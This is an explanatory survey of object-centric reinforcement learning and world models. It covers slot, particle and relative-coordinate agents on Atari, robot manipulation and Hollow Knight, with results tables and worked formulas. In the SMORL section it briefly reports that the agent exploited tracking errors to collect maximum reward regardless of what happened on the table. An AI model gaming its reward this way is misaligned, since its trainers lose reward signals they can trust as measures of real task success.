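In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) tested whether an agent that had learned the standard game could play altered versions without more practice, much as Dubey and colleagues tested people on disguised games.

A schema is a rule that predicts an attribute of an object, or a reward, from conditions that must all hold at the previous step. The conditions can include an action. Several schemas can predict the same thing, and the prediction is made if the conditions of any one of them are met. The network learns schemas one at a time and keeps only those that make no false predictions on its data. It plans by working backward from a future reward. For example, the ball must hit a brick to score points, so it must follow a certain path, and the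 paddle must be in the right place to put it on that path.

Kansky and colleagues compared this system with A3C, a model-free agent. They gave one version of A3C only the image, and gave another the image plus channels showing what kind of object each pixel belonged to and where the parts of the paddle were. The table gives average scores per game. Juggling has three balls and no bricks, and a perfect player would score zero.

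| Change to the game | A3C, image | A3C, image and objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Group of bricks that moves when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Juggling | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

Information about objects helped A3C in two of the four games, though A3C's scores varied too much to show how large the benefit was. In the other two games, the information made almost no difference. Most of the Schema Network's lead therefore seems to come from learning rules that apply wherever the same situation occurs and using them to plan.

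The comparison is not entirely even. A3C had only 200,000 frames of practice, which is very little for a model-free agent, and might have done better with more. The Schema Network had half as many frames, on a smaller version of the game. It also received its objects as input, with a separate record for every pixel-sized part of the bricks, paddle, ball and walls. Kansky and colleagues did not build a vision system to find and track them.

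### Policies that accept any number of objects

A standard policy network takes a fixed-length list of numbers, so it can't accept an extra object. Policies designed for objects avoid this by sharing weights between objects and ignoring their order, as do the networks for planets that Battaglia and colleagues described. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several ways to do this, including graph neural networks, attention and deep sets. Deep sets apply one function to every object and then pool the results.

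Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius (2020), in *Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations*, use attention guided by a goal, such as moving the red ball to a certain place. If zₙ is the record of object *n* and g is the goal, the policy computes

A = Σₙ αₙ v(zₙ), where αₙ = exp(q(g) · k(zₙ) / √d) / Σₘ exp(q(g) · k(zₘ) / √d)

Here q, k and v are learned linear maps, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. A small network then chooses an action from A and g. Suppose the red ball matches the goal with a score of 3 and a blue box has a score of 0. The ball gets an attention weight of e³ / (e³ + 1), or 0.95. With nine other objects, all with scores of 0, the policy can still run with the same parameters, but the ball's attention weight falls to 0.69. A policy that accepts any number of objects may therefore get worse as the number grows.

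This policy collects information from the objects in one step. Graph layers or several layers of attention can first pass information between pairs of objects, so that the policy can account for relations such as a box blocking the ball's path.

### Learning the objects from pixels

Zadaianchuk and colleagues built their policy into an agent called SMORL, which controls a simulated robot arm that pushes pucks around a table. A video model gives SMORL the appearance, position, size and depth of each object. SMORL receives no external rewards. In training, it picks a visible object and a target position, then computes its own reward, which is higher the closer the object gets to the target.

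Calculating the reward requires identifying which object is which. Zadaianchuk and colleagues first relied on the video model's tracking, but the agent exploited tracking errors that gave it maximum reward regardless of what happened on the table, so they switched to matching objects by appearance. At test time, SMORL receives a picture of the desired arrangement, turns it into a list of goals and works through them one at a time.

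Given the true positions of the pucks, SMORL could rearrange three or four of them. A standard agent given the same positions as one long list did about as well with two pucks but couldn't rearrange three or four. Working from pixels, SMORL rearranged one or two pucks better than two agents that compressed the scene into a single vector, but much worse than the standard agent with true positions, perhaps because its video model handled hidden objects badly.

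In *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked which tasks benefit from slots. They used simple 2D scenes that slot models could separate into objects well. They first trained the slot models on images, then trained policies on four tasks for two million steps each. The table compares success rates for slots and other representations.

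| Task | Slots | Other representations |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a fixed target and avoid other objects | Above 80% | Above 80%, except for pretrained single vectors |
| Push the target to a goal area | About 80% for SLATE, but three other slot models failed | About 80% for a convolutional network trained on the task |
| Find the one object with no duplicate | Close to the result with true object states, except for IODINE | About 50% for separate object vectors trained on the task, and lower for the rest |
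| Find the object with the odd colour or shape | Same pattern | Same pattern |

Slots clearly helped only when the agent had to compare objects with one another. Agents using MAE patches failed at these comparisons, even though DINOv2 patches had worked for similar comparisons in question answering. The difference between the vision networks may explain some of this. An agent that gets a reward only when it reaches the right object also has much less to learn from than a network trained on labelled answers, so it may benefit more from having its features grouped in advance.

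How the policy processes the slots matters as much as the slots themselves. Yoon and colleagues tried a fully connected network in place of the transformer that combined SLATE's slots. The success rate fell from 98% to 24% for finding the object with no duplicate and from 79% to 3% for pushing the target, but only from 98.5% to 90% for reaching a fixed target.

Slots also improved sample efficiency on the comparison tasks, but the convolutional network trained from scratch learned faster on the pushing task. The sample counts cover only practice on the task, not the images used to train the slots beforehand.

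Even agents given true object descriptions can generalise poorly. When Yoon and colleagues introduced unfamiliar colours into the comparison tasks, the score of an agent that received the true states fell from almost 100% to between 2% and 30%. Its input identified each type of object by an arbitrary number, so the agent could not interpret numbers it had never seen. Performance mostly fell less with slots. In a simulated task with a three-fingered robot, SLATE separated the objects imperfectly, but an agent using it still learned to touch the right one faster than agents using a convolutional network or a single vector.

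### Training on three cubes and testing on six

SMORL treats its goals as independent, which is a problem when moving one object disturbs another. Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024), in *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, built an agent that accounts for such interactions. The agent sees a table through two cameras and has to push coloured cubes with a simulated robot arm to the positions in a goal picture. It represents each image with 24 "particles" instead of slots. Each particle has an explicit position and size, and only four numbers for the appearance of the region around it. A transformer compares the particles from both cameras with one another and with those from the goal picture.

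The researchers trained the agent with three cubes and tested it with other numbers of cubes. The last two columns show how often it placed all the cubes and the average share it placed.

| Cubes in the test | All cubes placed | Share of cubes placed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 96.3% | 98.1% |
| 3 (as in training) | 83.8% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 72.3% | 91.2% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 87.6% |
| 6 | 39.8% | 82.6% |

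The drop in the middle column is partly due to more cubes giving the agent more chances to fail. If it had still placed each cube 94.2% of the time, independently of the others, it would have placed all six in about 70% of trials. The rest of the drop, from 70% to 40%, came from handling each cube less well. Training on several objects was essential. Agents trained on one or two cubes did much worse when just one more was added, probably because they had met fewer situations in which cubes got in each other's way.

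In another test, the goal picture showed three cubes of different colours, and the table held 12 cubes, four of each colour. The agent sorted them by colour around the goal positions. Haramati and colleagues show this in pictures but give no success rate.

They also prove a guarantee for attention-based agents. It assumes that the true value of an action is an average over the objects, where each object's contribution is an attention-weighted mix of terms for all of them. Suppose that for up to M objects the learned values are within ε of the true ones and the attention weights are within δ. With M + k objects, the error is then at most

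3ε + (3(M + k) + 2) δ / (1 − γ)

where γ sets how much future rewards count. The bound grows steadily with the number of extra objects instead of exploding. But it applies only for k up to M − 1, so training on three cubes gives a guarantee for five at most, not for six or 12. It is also loose. If γ is 0.99, for example, the multiplier of δ for five cubes is 1,700, while the largest possible value of an action is 100. The guarantee therefore means little unless the attention weights are almost exactly right.

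When Slot Attention replaced the particles, the agent did as well as before with one cube but succeeded in about 0% of trials with two. Slot Attention often put both cubes in the same slot, and the agent learned to push them to the midpoint between their two goals. That was probably the best it could do with an input that gave only one position for both cubes. The particles avoided this problem because each one had too little capacity to represent two cubes.

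All of these experiments used rewards based on the cubes' true positions. When Haramati and colleagues calculated the reward from the particles instead, success with three cubes fell from 92% to 58%. They attribute the drop to noise and to cubes hiding one another, and expect it to make training on a real robot harder.

### Robots that learn by imitation

Robots often learn by copying demonstrations instead of seeking rewards. Chapin and colleagues (2025), in *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?*, note that a single vector has to represent every arrangement of objects a robot might meet. To test alternatives, researchers keep the policy the same and change only the vision network that feeds it. *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (2026) does this with a transformer policy that treats slots, patches and single vectors all as sets of tokens, so its design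 doesn't favour any of them.

*Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025) compares these three kinds of representation in simulation and on real robots. Policies that used slots from models such as DINOSAUR and VideoSAUR performed better when lighting or texture changed or distracting objects were present, even when the slot models had not been trained on robot tasks.

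*More Structure, Not More Capacity* (Li, Chapin et al., 2026) measured the benefit on a basic simulated task in which a robot arm picks up a cube. The policy succeeded in 55.0% of trials with frozen slots from SPOT, compared with 32.6% with a single vector from DINO. A grid of patches with 16 times as many tokens did no better than the single vector, so the slots' advantage did not come from giving the policy more vectors. Better information about position reduced near misses but left failures to grasp the cube unchanged.

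### Perfect objects in Atari games

In all of these experiments, an agent may fail because its vision network misses or merges objects. Experiments on Atari games can rule out this cause by using OCAtari, a tool that reads the exact type and position of each object from the game's memory and gives them to the agent. A companion tool, HackAtari, alters the games, for example by hiding the opponent in Pong or stopping the cars in Freeway.

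Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, used both tools to test agents on 13 games. Each agent practised for 40 million frames, and the researchers trained it five times. They scored it on a human-normalised scale:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

A score of 1 is human level. To limit the effect of extreme results, they averaged only the middle half of the scores.

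A transformer that received the exact screen position of every object scored 0.54, lower than the 0.69 scored by an agent with a convolutional network that saw only pixels.

Derstroff and colleagues blame the coordinates. In the game Asterix, the player moves between rows to collect objects such as cauldrons. Suppose Asterix is at row 1, column 0 and a cauldron is at row 1, column 5. In another scene, Asterix is at (3, 4) and the cauldron is at (3, 9). The agent should move right in both cases, but the two scenes have different coordinates. Subtracting Asterix's position from the cauldron's gives the same result each time:

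(1, 5) − (1, 0) = (0, 5) and (3, 9) − (3, 4) = (0, 5)

On a grid with eight rows and ten columns, a cauldron can be five columns to the right of Asterix in 40 different places. An agent that uses screen coordinates may have to learn the same response separately for each place, while one that uses relative coordinates needs to learn it only once.

Their method, ORCA, chooses one object as the anchor, usually the player's character, and subtracts the anchor's position and velocity from those of every object. ORBiT is a transformer that takes these relative positions and velocities as input. The table compares ORBiT with the other agents. The last two columns show how much performance each agent lost when the picture shifted on the screen and when HackAtari altered the game. Each of these two tests used ten of the 13 games.

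| Network | Input | Human-normalised score | Loss, shifted picture | Loss, altered game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | pixels | 0.69 | 88% | 7% |
| Fully connected | screen coordinates | 0.62 | 44% | 62% |
| Fully connected | relative coordinates | 0.77 | 5% | 7% |
| Transformer | screen coordinates | 0.54 | 50% | 30% |
| Transformer (ORBiT) | relative coordinates | 1.10 | about 1% | 4% |

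The resistance to shifted pictures is built into the method, because moving every object by the same amount leaves the relative coordinates unchanged. The improvement in the original games is more informative, because a network given screen coordinates could in principle learn to compute the relative ones itself by subtraction. The transformer evidently did not learn this well enough in 40 million frames of training.

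The transformers' shared network structure made them robust to the order in which objects were listed. When the researchers shuffled the list, the fully connected agents lost 85% to 93% of their performance, with or without relative coordinates, while the transformers lost almost nothing. Neither relative coordinates nor robustness to object order was enough by itself to reach human-level performance.

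ORBiT's overall lead comes from four of the 13 games (Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Tennis). The pixel agent had the higher mean score in eight games, including Ms. Pac-Man, Kangaroo and Space Invaders, and the two tied in Freeway. In Asterix, ORBiT scored about 214,000 points, compared with about 11,000 for the same transformer with screen coordinates and 2,800 for the pixel agent. In Pong, relative coordinates made the transformer slightly worse, perhaps because absolute position is useful there.

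The pixel agent lost only 7% in the altered games, so they don't show that an agent must be object-based to be robust. Relative coordinates mainly fixed a weakness of the object-based agents. When the opponent in Pong was hidden, for example, the transformer with screen coordinates fell from an average score of 18 to −20, while ORBiT and the pixel agent played as well as before. All the agents did poorly on a later level of Ms. Pac-Man, where ORBiT's score fell from 2,449 to 214 and the pixel agent's from 3,907 to 466.

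### Choosing what to measure from

Derstroff and colleagues studied the choice of anchor in Tag, a simple game in which the player must catch a moving target among five distractors. They trained ORBiT with four different anchors and counted its catches in 500 steps.

| Anchor | Catches |
|---|---|
| Player | 22.4 |
| Target | 20.7 |
| Fixed landmark | 1.4 |
| Distractor | 0.7 |
| None (screen coordinates) | 1.8 |

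Measuring coordinates from a fixed landmark protects against a shifted picture as well as measuring them from the player does, but it did not help the agent catch the target. The coordinates help only if they express a relation the agent needs for its decisions, in this case the direction and distance from the player to the target. With the player as the anchor, ORBiT caught the target as often with ten distractors as with the five it had trained on.

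In a simulation of table football, the researchers used the ball as the anchor because each side controls 11 figures rather than a single player. The transformer with screen coordinates scored 73 of the 50,000 goals in its matches against ORBiT. A fully connected network that received the positions of the rods and ball scored 330.

These results are strong evidence that a list of objects may not help an agent if the list leaves the important relations implicit. They don't show that every agent needs relative coordinates. Haramati and colleagues' transformer learned to push several cubes using particles with positions in the image, though the task and training method were different.

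The anchor also relies on human knowledge, since Derstroff and colleagues chose it by hand for each game, much as Diuk and colleagues had chosen the relations for Taxi. A graph network that measures the offset between every pair of objects would need no anchor, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of objects. Derstroff and colleagues did not test such a network. They also assumed perfect object detection, so it is unclear how much of its advantage ORBiT would keep if it had to detect the objects, including the anchor, from pixels.

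## World models made of objects

ORBiT learns which action to take but doesn't predict what the objects will do next. Other agents combine object representations with a world model, which lets them simulate actions before taking them.

### One function for every pair

In 2016, Peter Battaglia and colleagues introduced the interaction network, which shares its functions across objects as in the example of the planets. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* writes a version of its formula as

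dᵢ′ = f(dᵢ, cᵢ, a) + Σⱼ g(dᵢ, dⱼ, cⱼ)

Here dᵢ holds the changing properties of object *i*, such as position and velocity, cᵢ holds its fixed properties, such as colour and mass, and *a* is the agent's action. The function f predicts what the object would do alone, and g adds the effect of object *j*. The sum covers only the objects interacting with *i* at that moment. The full version also includes random noise.

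Suppose ball 1 rolls to the right at a speed of 2 and hits ball 2, which is at rest. If the balls have equal mass and lose no energy, they exchange velocities. For velocity, f can leave the old value unchanged, and g can be

g = vⱼ − vᵢ if the balls touch and are moving toward each other, and 0 otherwise

Ball 1 then gets 2 + (0 − 2) = 0, and ball 2 gets 0 + (2 − 0) = 2.

Adding a third ball at rest farther to the right makes six ordered pairs instead of two, but g is 0 for the four that include ball 3, because it isn't touching anything. When ball 2 reaches it, the same g predicts that ball 2 stops and ball 3 moves off at a speed of 2, so the network needs no examples with three balls.

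This g works only for equal masses. In general, the velocity of object *i* changes by 2mⱼ/(mᵢ + mⱼ) × (vⱼ − vᵢ), so g must also take the mass of object *i* as an input, which the formula above omits. Adding the effects can also give the wrong result. If balls with velocities of 2 and −2 hit a resting ball from both sides at once, they should bounce back, but the sum brings all three to a stop. A predictor can avoid this by computing forces over very short time steps, since forces add, or by passing information between the objects several times before computing the result.

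### Early predictors that worked from images

The first interaction networks received the objects' true states. COBRA, built by Nicholas Watters and colleagues in 2019, got its object representations from MONet and used curiosity-driven exploration. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* notes that COBRA did not model interactions between objects, so it could not predict collisions. OP3, also from 2019, modeled these interactions using the same functions for every object and could plan how to stack blocks.

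Contrastive structured world models (2019) are trained by pulling the predicted next state toward the encoding of the actual next frame and pushing it away from the encodings of unrelated frames, without reconstructing the image. SlotFormer (2022) uses a transformer to predict the next frame's slots from those of several earlier frames, then feeds its predictions back in to predict further ahead.

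COBRA and OP3 needed many episodes of random actions before they could do anything useful, as *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* points out. Recent agents differ mainly in how they get their objects and how they use their predictions.

| Agent | Where the objects come from | How it uses the world model | Runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC-STORM | Pretrained segmenter and a few labelled frames | Practice in imagination | 5 for Atari, 3 for Hollow Knight |
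| SOLD | Slots, pretrained and then fine-tuned | Practice in imagination | 3 |
| STICA | Slots learned together with the world model | Practice in imagination | 3 |
| FIOC-WM | Slots on pretrained features | Planning or reinforcement learning, guided by a high-level policy | 5 or 10 |
| ObjectZero | Pretrained slots, frozen | Tree search | 3 |
| COMET | Pretrained slots, frozen | Tree search | 3 |

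### Practice in imagination

The usual comparison is DreamerV3, a general-purpose agent by Danijar Hafner and colleagues that compresses each frame into one undivided state. It learns its policy in imagination, which means from outcomes predicted by its world model rather than from actions taken in the real environment. Starting from a real situation, the policy chooses an action and the world model predicts the next state and reward. They repeat this, typically for 15 steps, and the agent then uses the predicted rewards to improve its policy.

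*Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness in training world models to reconstruct frames. An object of 8 by 8 pixels covers less than 2% of a 64 by 64 frame, so a model can reconstruct the frame well and still leave the object out. In the video game Hollow Knight, STORM, a similar agent that uses a transformer, reconstructed the scenery but not the boss that the player has to fight.

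The agent OC-STORM gives its world model a separate vector for each important object. A person labels these objects in about 6 to 12 frames, and Cutie, a segmenter trained on natural images, finds them in the remaining frames. The world model also receives a small version of the whole image.

The researchers tested this on 26 Atari games, with 100,000 steps of practice in each. The table shows mean human-normalised scores in per cent. In 13 of the games, the segmenter could consistently find every object that mattered.

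| Agent | All games | Every object found | Some objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 114.2 | 147.7 | 80.8 |
| STORM with objects (OC-STORM) | 134.8 | 186.2 | 83.4 |
| DreamerV3 | 106.6 | 144.0 | 69.2 |
| DreamerV3 with objects | 119.4 | 160.8 | 78.0 |

Objects helped more in games where the segmenter could find every object, but the mean scores depend heavily on a few games. In Krull, OC-STORM scored 9,715 and STORM 6,522, while a human beats random play by only 1,068 points. Krull accounts for more than half of OC-STORM's overall lead. Without it, the lead in games where the segmenter could find every object would fall from 38.5 percentage points to about 17. The median over all games barely changed, from 42.5% to 43.8%.

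These agents used lightweight settings. The original DreamerV3 results average 128%. DIAMOND, which predicts whole frames with a diffusion model and has no object vectors, reached 146% but needed about 15 times as much compute as OC-STORM.

Hollow Knight is a better test of the original idea because its scenes are much busier. After 100,000 steps, or about three hours of play, OC-STORM beat the boss Mage Lord in 48% of fights, compared with 5% for STORM. It beat Hornet Protector every time, compared with 67% for STORM. Against God Tamer, OC-STORM had a higher average score but won less often (55% of fights, compared with 70% for STORM). Neither agent beat the hardest boss, Pure Vessel, after 100,000 steps, but after 400,000 steps OC-STORM won 13% of those fights and STORM won 7%.

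### Learning the objects without labels

*SOLD* (Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues, 2024) uses slots from the video model SAVi instead of labels. It first trains SAVi on about a million frames of a robot arm moving at random, then keeps training it while the agent learns. Random movements almost never lift a block, so if SAVi was frozen after the first stage, blocks dissolved in its reconstructions as the arm lifted them. With further training, SAVi reconstructed them accurately.

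The table shows success rates in per cent on six of the eight tasks. The target has a known colour in the first three, and is the object whose colour differs from the rest in the others. The middle column gives results for a version of SOLD that stores the scene in one vector.

| Task | DreamerV3 | SOLD with one vector | SOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known colour: reach | 87.4 | 83.2 | 97.9 |
| Known colour: push | 97.1 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
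| Known colour: pick up | 96.7 | 22.9 | 85.8 |
| Odd one out: reach | 14.6 | 11.3 | 91.8 |
| Odd one out: push | 70.0 | 10.5 | 80.6 |
| Odd one out: pick up | 33.9 | 0.7 | 56.4 |

SOLD's biggest advantage is in tasks where the agent has to compare objects. Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern for agents without world models. DreamerV3 is better than SOLD at pushing and picking up a block of a known colour. On the last task, both agents' results varied so much between runs that SOLD's lead is uncertain.

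SOLD and DreamerV3 each had about 12 million parameters in this comparison. The version of SOLD that used a single vector instead of slots had about 60 million and was otherwise the same design, so its poor results are good evidence that slots are better than a single vector. Image patches might have done well too, as in question answering.

SOLD's policy can also attend to slots from earlier frames. In one pushing task, after the sphere marking the goal had been hidden for 15 steps, the policy attended to the sphere's slot from the last frame in which it was visible. This is a simple way to handle a hidden object that stays still, but it would not be enough for one that moves.

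*Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* introduced STICA in November 2025. STICA needs neither labels nor pretraining. It learns its slots while it learns to act, and it stores the unchanging background in a separate vector rather than in the slots. The main tests were eight tasks in Safety Gym, a 3D world where objects constantly enter and leave the agent's first-person view. After 100,000 steps, STICA's mean score was 12.4, compared with 10.2 for DreamerV3. In one task that involved pressing the right button among several, STICA scored 11.5 and DreamerV3 scored 4.0. DreamerV3 scored higher on the simplest task, 19.1 to 13.6.

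Most of STICA's advantage comes from parts other than its world model. When the researchers kept the object-based world model but removed the other new parts, the agent did only marginally better on two button tasks than TWM, a similar agent without object representations. Policy and value networks that process objects separately helped noticeably, and so did an attention mechanism that the researchers call causal.

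This mechanism gives each object a score *p* between 0 and 1, multiplies the policy's attention to the object by *p*, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the policy puts 0.4 of its attention on the target, 0.4 on a mark on the floor and 0.2 on its own summary token, which is never multiplied by a score. With scores of 0.9 for the target and 0.1 for the mark, these become 0.60, 0.07 and 0.33. The scores measure how much relevance the network has learned to assign to each object, and the COMET paper, which adopts the mechanism, cautions against reading them as causal effects.

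### Planning with objects

FIOC-WM, also from November 2025, uses its world model to divide long tasks into interactions between objects. One policy chooses which objects should interact next, such as the robot arm and a kettle, then the kettle and the stove. A second policy finds the movements that produce each interaction. The slots come from Slot Attention applied to the features of pretrained vision networks, including DINOv2.

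In one test, *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* trained agents with three objects and tested them with more. The table shows success rates. The third column shows results for Haramati and colleagues' agent, which represents objects but has no world model.

| Objects | DreamerV3 | Objects, no world model | FIOC-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (as in training) | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
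| 6 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

Representing objects evidently helps a lot when their number changes, but an agent can get most of this benefit without predicting anything.

FIOC-WM's pretrained features explain little of its lead over DreamerV3. Giving DreamerV3 DINO features too raised its success rate by only 2 to 4 points on three tasks, still below FIOC-WM's. The high-level policy matters more. On Libero, a set of household robot tasks, removing this policy cut FIOC-WM's success rate from 0.81 to 0.58, below the 0.65 that DreamerV3 scored with its own input.

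FIOC-WM also relied on DreamerV3 for training data. Except in the simplest environment, its world model learned from 2,000 episodes recorded by trained DreamerV3 agents. With episodes of random actions instead, success on Libero fell to 0.64. These experiments therefore can't show that FIOC-WM needs less practice than DreamerV3.

ObjectZero and COMET plan with Monte Carlo tree search. The agent tries out sequences of actions inside the world model and spends more of its simulations on the ones that look promising. If N(a) is the number of times the search tried action *a* first, COMET trains its policy to choose that action with probability

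p(a) = N(a)^(1/T) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/T)

COMET runs 50 simulations for each decision and sets T to 0.25. If three actions get 30, 15 and 5 of these simulations, their probabilities are about 94%, 6% and 0.1%.

*Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (January 2026) built ObjectZero by replacing the convolutional networks of an existing agent, EfficientZeroV2, with frozen slots and graph networks. Its predictor follows the contrastive structured world models in summing the effects of all the other slots on each slot, whether or not their objects are interacting. ObjectZero learned faster than DreamerV3 when reaching for an object with a robot finger and did slightly better when lifting a block, but it was about level with EfficientZeroV2 in both tasks.

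This is close to a controlled test of adding object representations to a planning agent, and it showed no clear benefit, even though ObjectZero's slots had extra training beforehand. However, the test covered only two tasks, and neither requires the agent to compare objects.

COMET, from June 2026, was tested on a broader set of eight tasks, with 500,000 to 2 million steps of practice. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* compares it with UniZero rather than DreamerV3. COMET follows UniZero's training method, but UniZero does not divide its representation into objects. Because one action can affect each object differently, COMET combines the action with every slot before predicting what happens. Versions that predicted all the slots from a single action vector did poorly.

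COMET had a higher average score than UniZero early in training. Its clearest successes were again on the two tasks that involve finding the object that differs from the others. It only matched the other agents at pushing an object to a goal in a simple 2D world and at a shooting game, and it did not beat them at lifting a block.

Causal-JEPA, a 2026 model by Heejeong Nam and colleagues, combines slots with V-JEPA's method of predicting features. Its training hides whole objects, so the network must infer their states from those of the other objects. Nam and colleagues report that hiding objects raised accuracy on counterfactual questions about videos by about 20 percentage points over the same network without object masking, and that the model planned about as well as one based on image patches while using roughly 1% as many input features.

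### Learning a game in minutes

EMPA, by Tsividis and colleagues (2021), learns much faster by assuming more. It receives a list of the objects on the screen with their types and positions, and it assumes that a game consists of a few kinds of rules, such as what happens when two types of object touch and what ends the game. EMPA works out which rules fit what it has seen, seeks out contacts whose results it doesn't know yet, and uses the rules to plan. On 90 simple video games, it learned about as quickly as people did, while deep reinforcement-learning agents needed far more practice. But EMPA never has to find an object in an image, and its designers chose a rule language that suits such games.

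AXIOM, introduced by Conor Heins and colleagues in 2025, starts from pixels. It represents each frame as a mixture of coloured blobs, one for each object, and models their motion with a set of linear rules. When no existing blob or rule fits, it adds a new one, and it later merges redundant ones. AXIOM learned simple games within 10,000 steps, or minutes of play. Its developers made the games, which had small, plainly coloured objects that blobs represent well, so the result is weak evidence about how the method would do in Hollow Knight or on a robot.

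### How errors in finding objects spread

An object-based world model depends on the method that finds its objects. Zhang and colleagues simulated detection failures in the Atari games Boxing and Pong by randomly replacing object vectors with zeros, and OC-STORM performed worse as they did this more often. An object that is missing for a few frames is a mild problem because the agent can detect that something is missing. Merged or swapped objects are worse because the predictor then computes the effects of things that aren't there.

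Training may not reveal such errors. COMET's predictor learns to reduce the squared difference between its predicted slots and those the frozen encoder extracts from the next frame. If the encoder puts a cube and the table in one slot, the predictor can reproduce that slot with no error, even though the model has no separate record of the cube. COMET's slots sometimes merged the cube with the background in the lifting and pushing tasks, and its researchers think this is why it did only moderately well there. Pushing requires objects to come close together, and when they did in the 2D pushing task, COMET's predictions became inaccurate and the encoder's slots became inconsistent.

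Errors also build up when a model predicts from its own predictions. If each step had an independent 2% chance of losing or swapping an object, about a quarter of 15-step imagined sequences would contain such an error. A policy trained on sequences with these errors learns from rewards for events that could not happen.

OC-STORM has difficulty with identical objects because its segmenter was designed mainly to track one object at a time. Object vectors also don't represent walls and open paths well, so OC-STORM keeps the whole image as an extra input. Crowded scenes also take a lot of computation. ObjectZero has to compute 20 pair effects for 5 slots and 380 for 20 slots.

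Deformable objects are harder still, because a single position and velocity can't describe a rope or a cloth. The main tests of these six agents include no cloth, rope or liquid. The closest task requires FIOC-WM to cut a peach with a knife, which violates its assumption that properties such as an object's shape stay the same over time. FIOC-WM succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 68% for DreamerV3 and 74% for Haramati and colleagues' agent, but these differences are well within the variation between runs.

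### Why the comparisons are rarely equal

The practice counts usually leave out pretraining, as in Yoon and colleagues' experiments. Most of COMET's tasks allow 500,000 steps of practice, but its slot models first trained on 300,000 to a million images. Mosbach and colleagues do shift SOLD's learning curves to account for its pretraining frames, and SOLD still learns faster than DreamerV3 on most tasks. OC-STORM's segmenter was trained on a large collection of labelled videos, which counts of game frames leave out.

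A comparison can be unequal even when the models have the same number of parameters, because a slot network applies the same weights to every object and so does more computing per parameter. DreamerV3 improves steadily as it grows from 12 million to 400 million parameters, and SOLD's comparison uses the 12-million version. STICA, with 35 million parameters, was compared with a 50-million-parameter DreamerV3, but the experiments don't show whether its lead would hold against the largest version.

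Computing time is part of the reason for these gaps. Training STICA once takes about five days on a high-end GPU, so running it on eight tasks with three seeds takes about 120 GPU-days, before testing any variations. Researchers also tend to change several things at once, and experiments that remove parts of STICA and FIOC-WM suggest that the new policy networks often matter more than the object-based predictions. As with the video predictors, a fairer comparison would change only whether the world model predicts slots or patches, and keep everything else the same, including the policy network.
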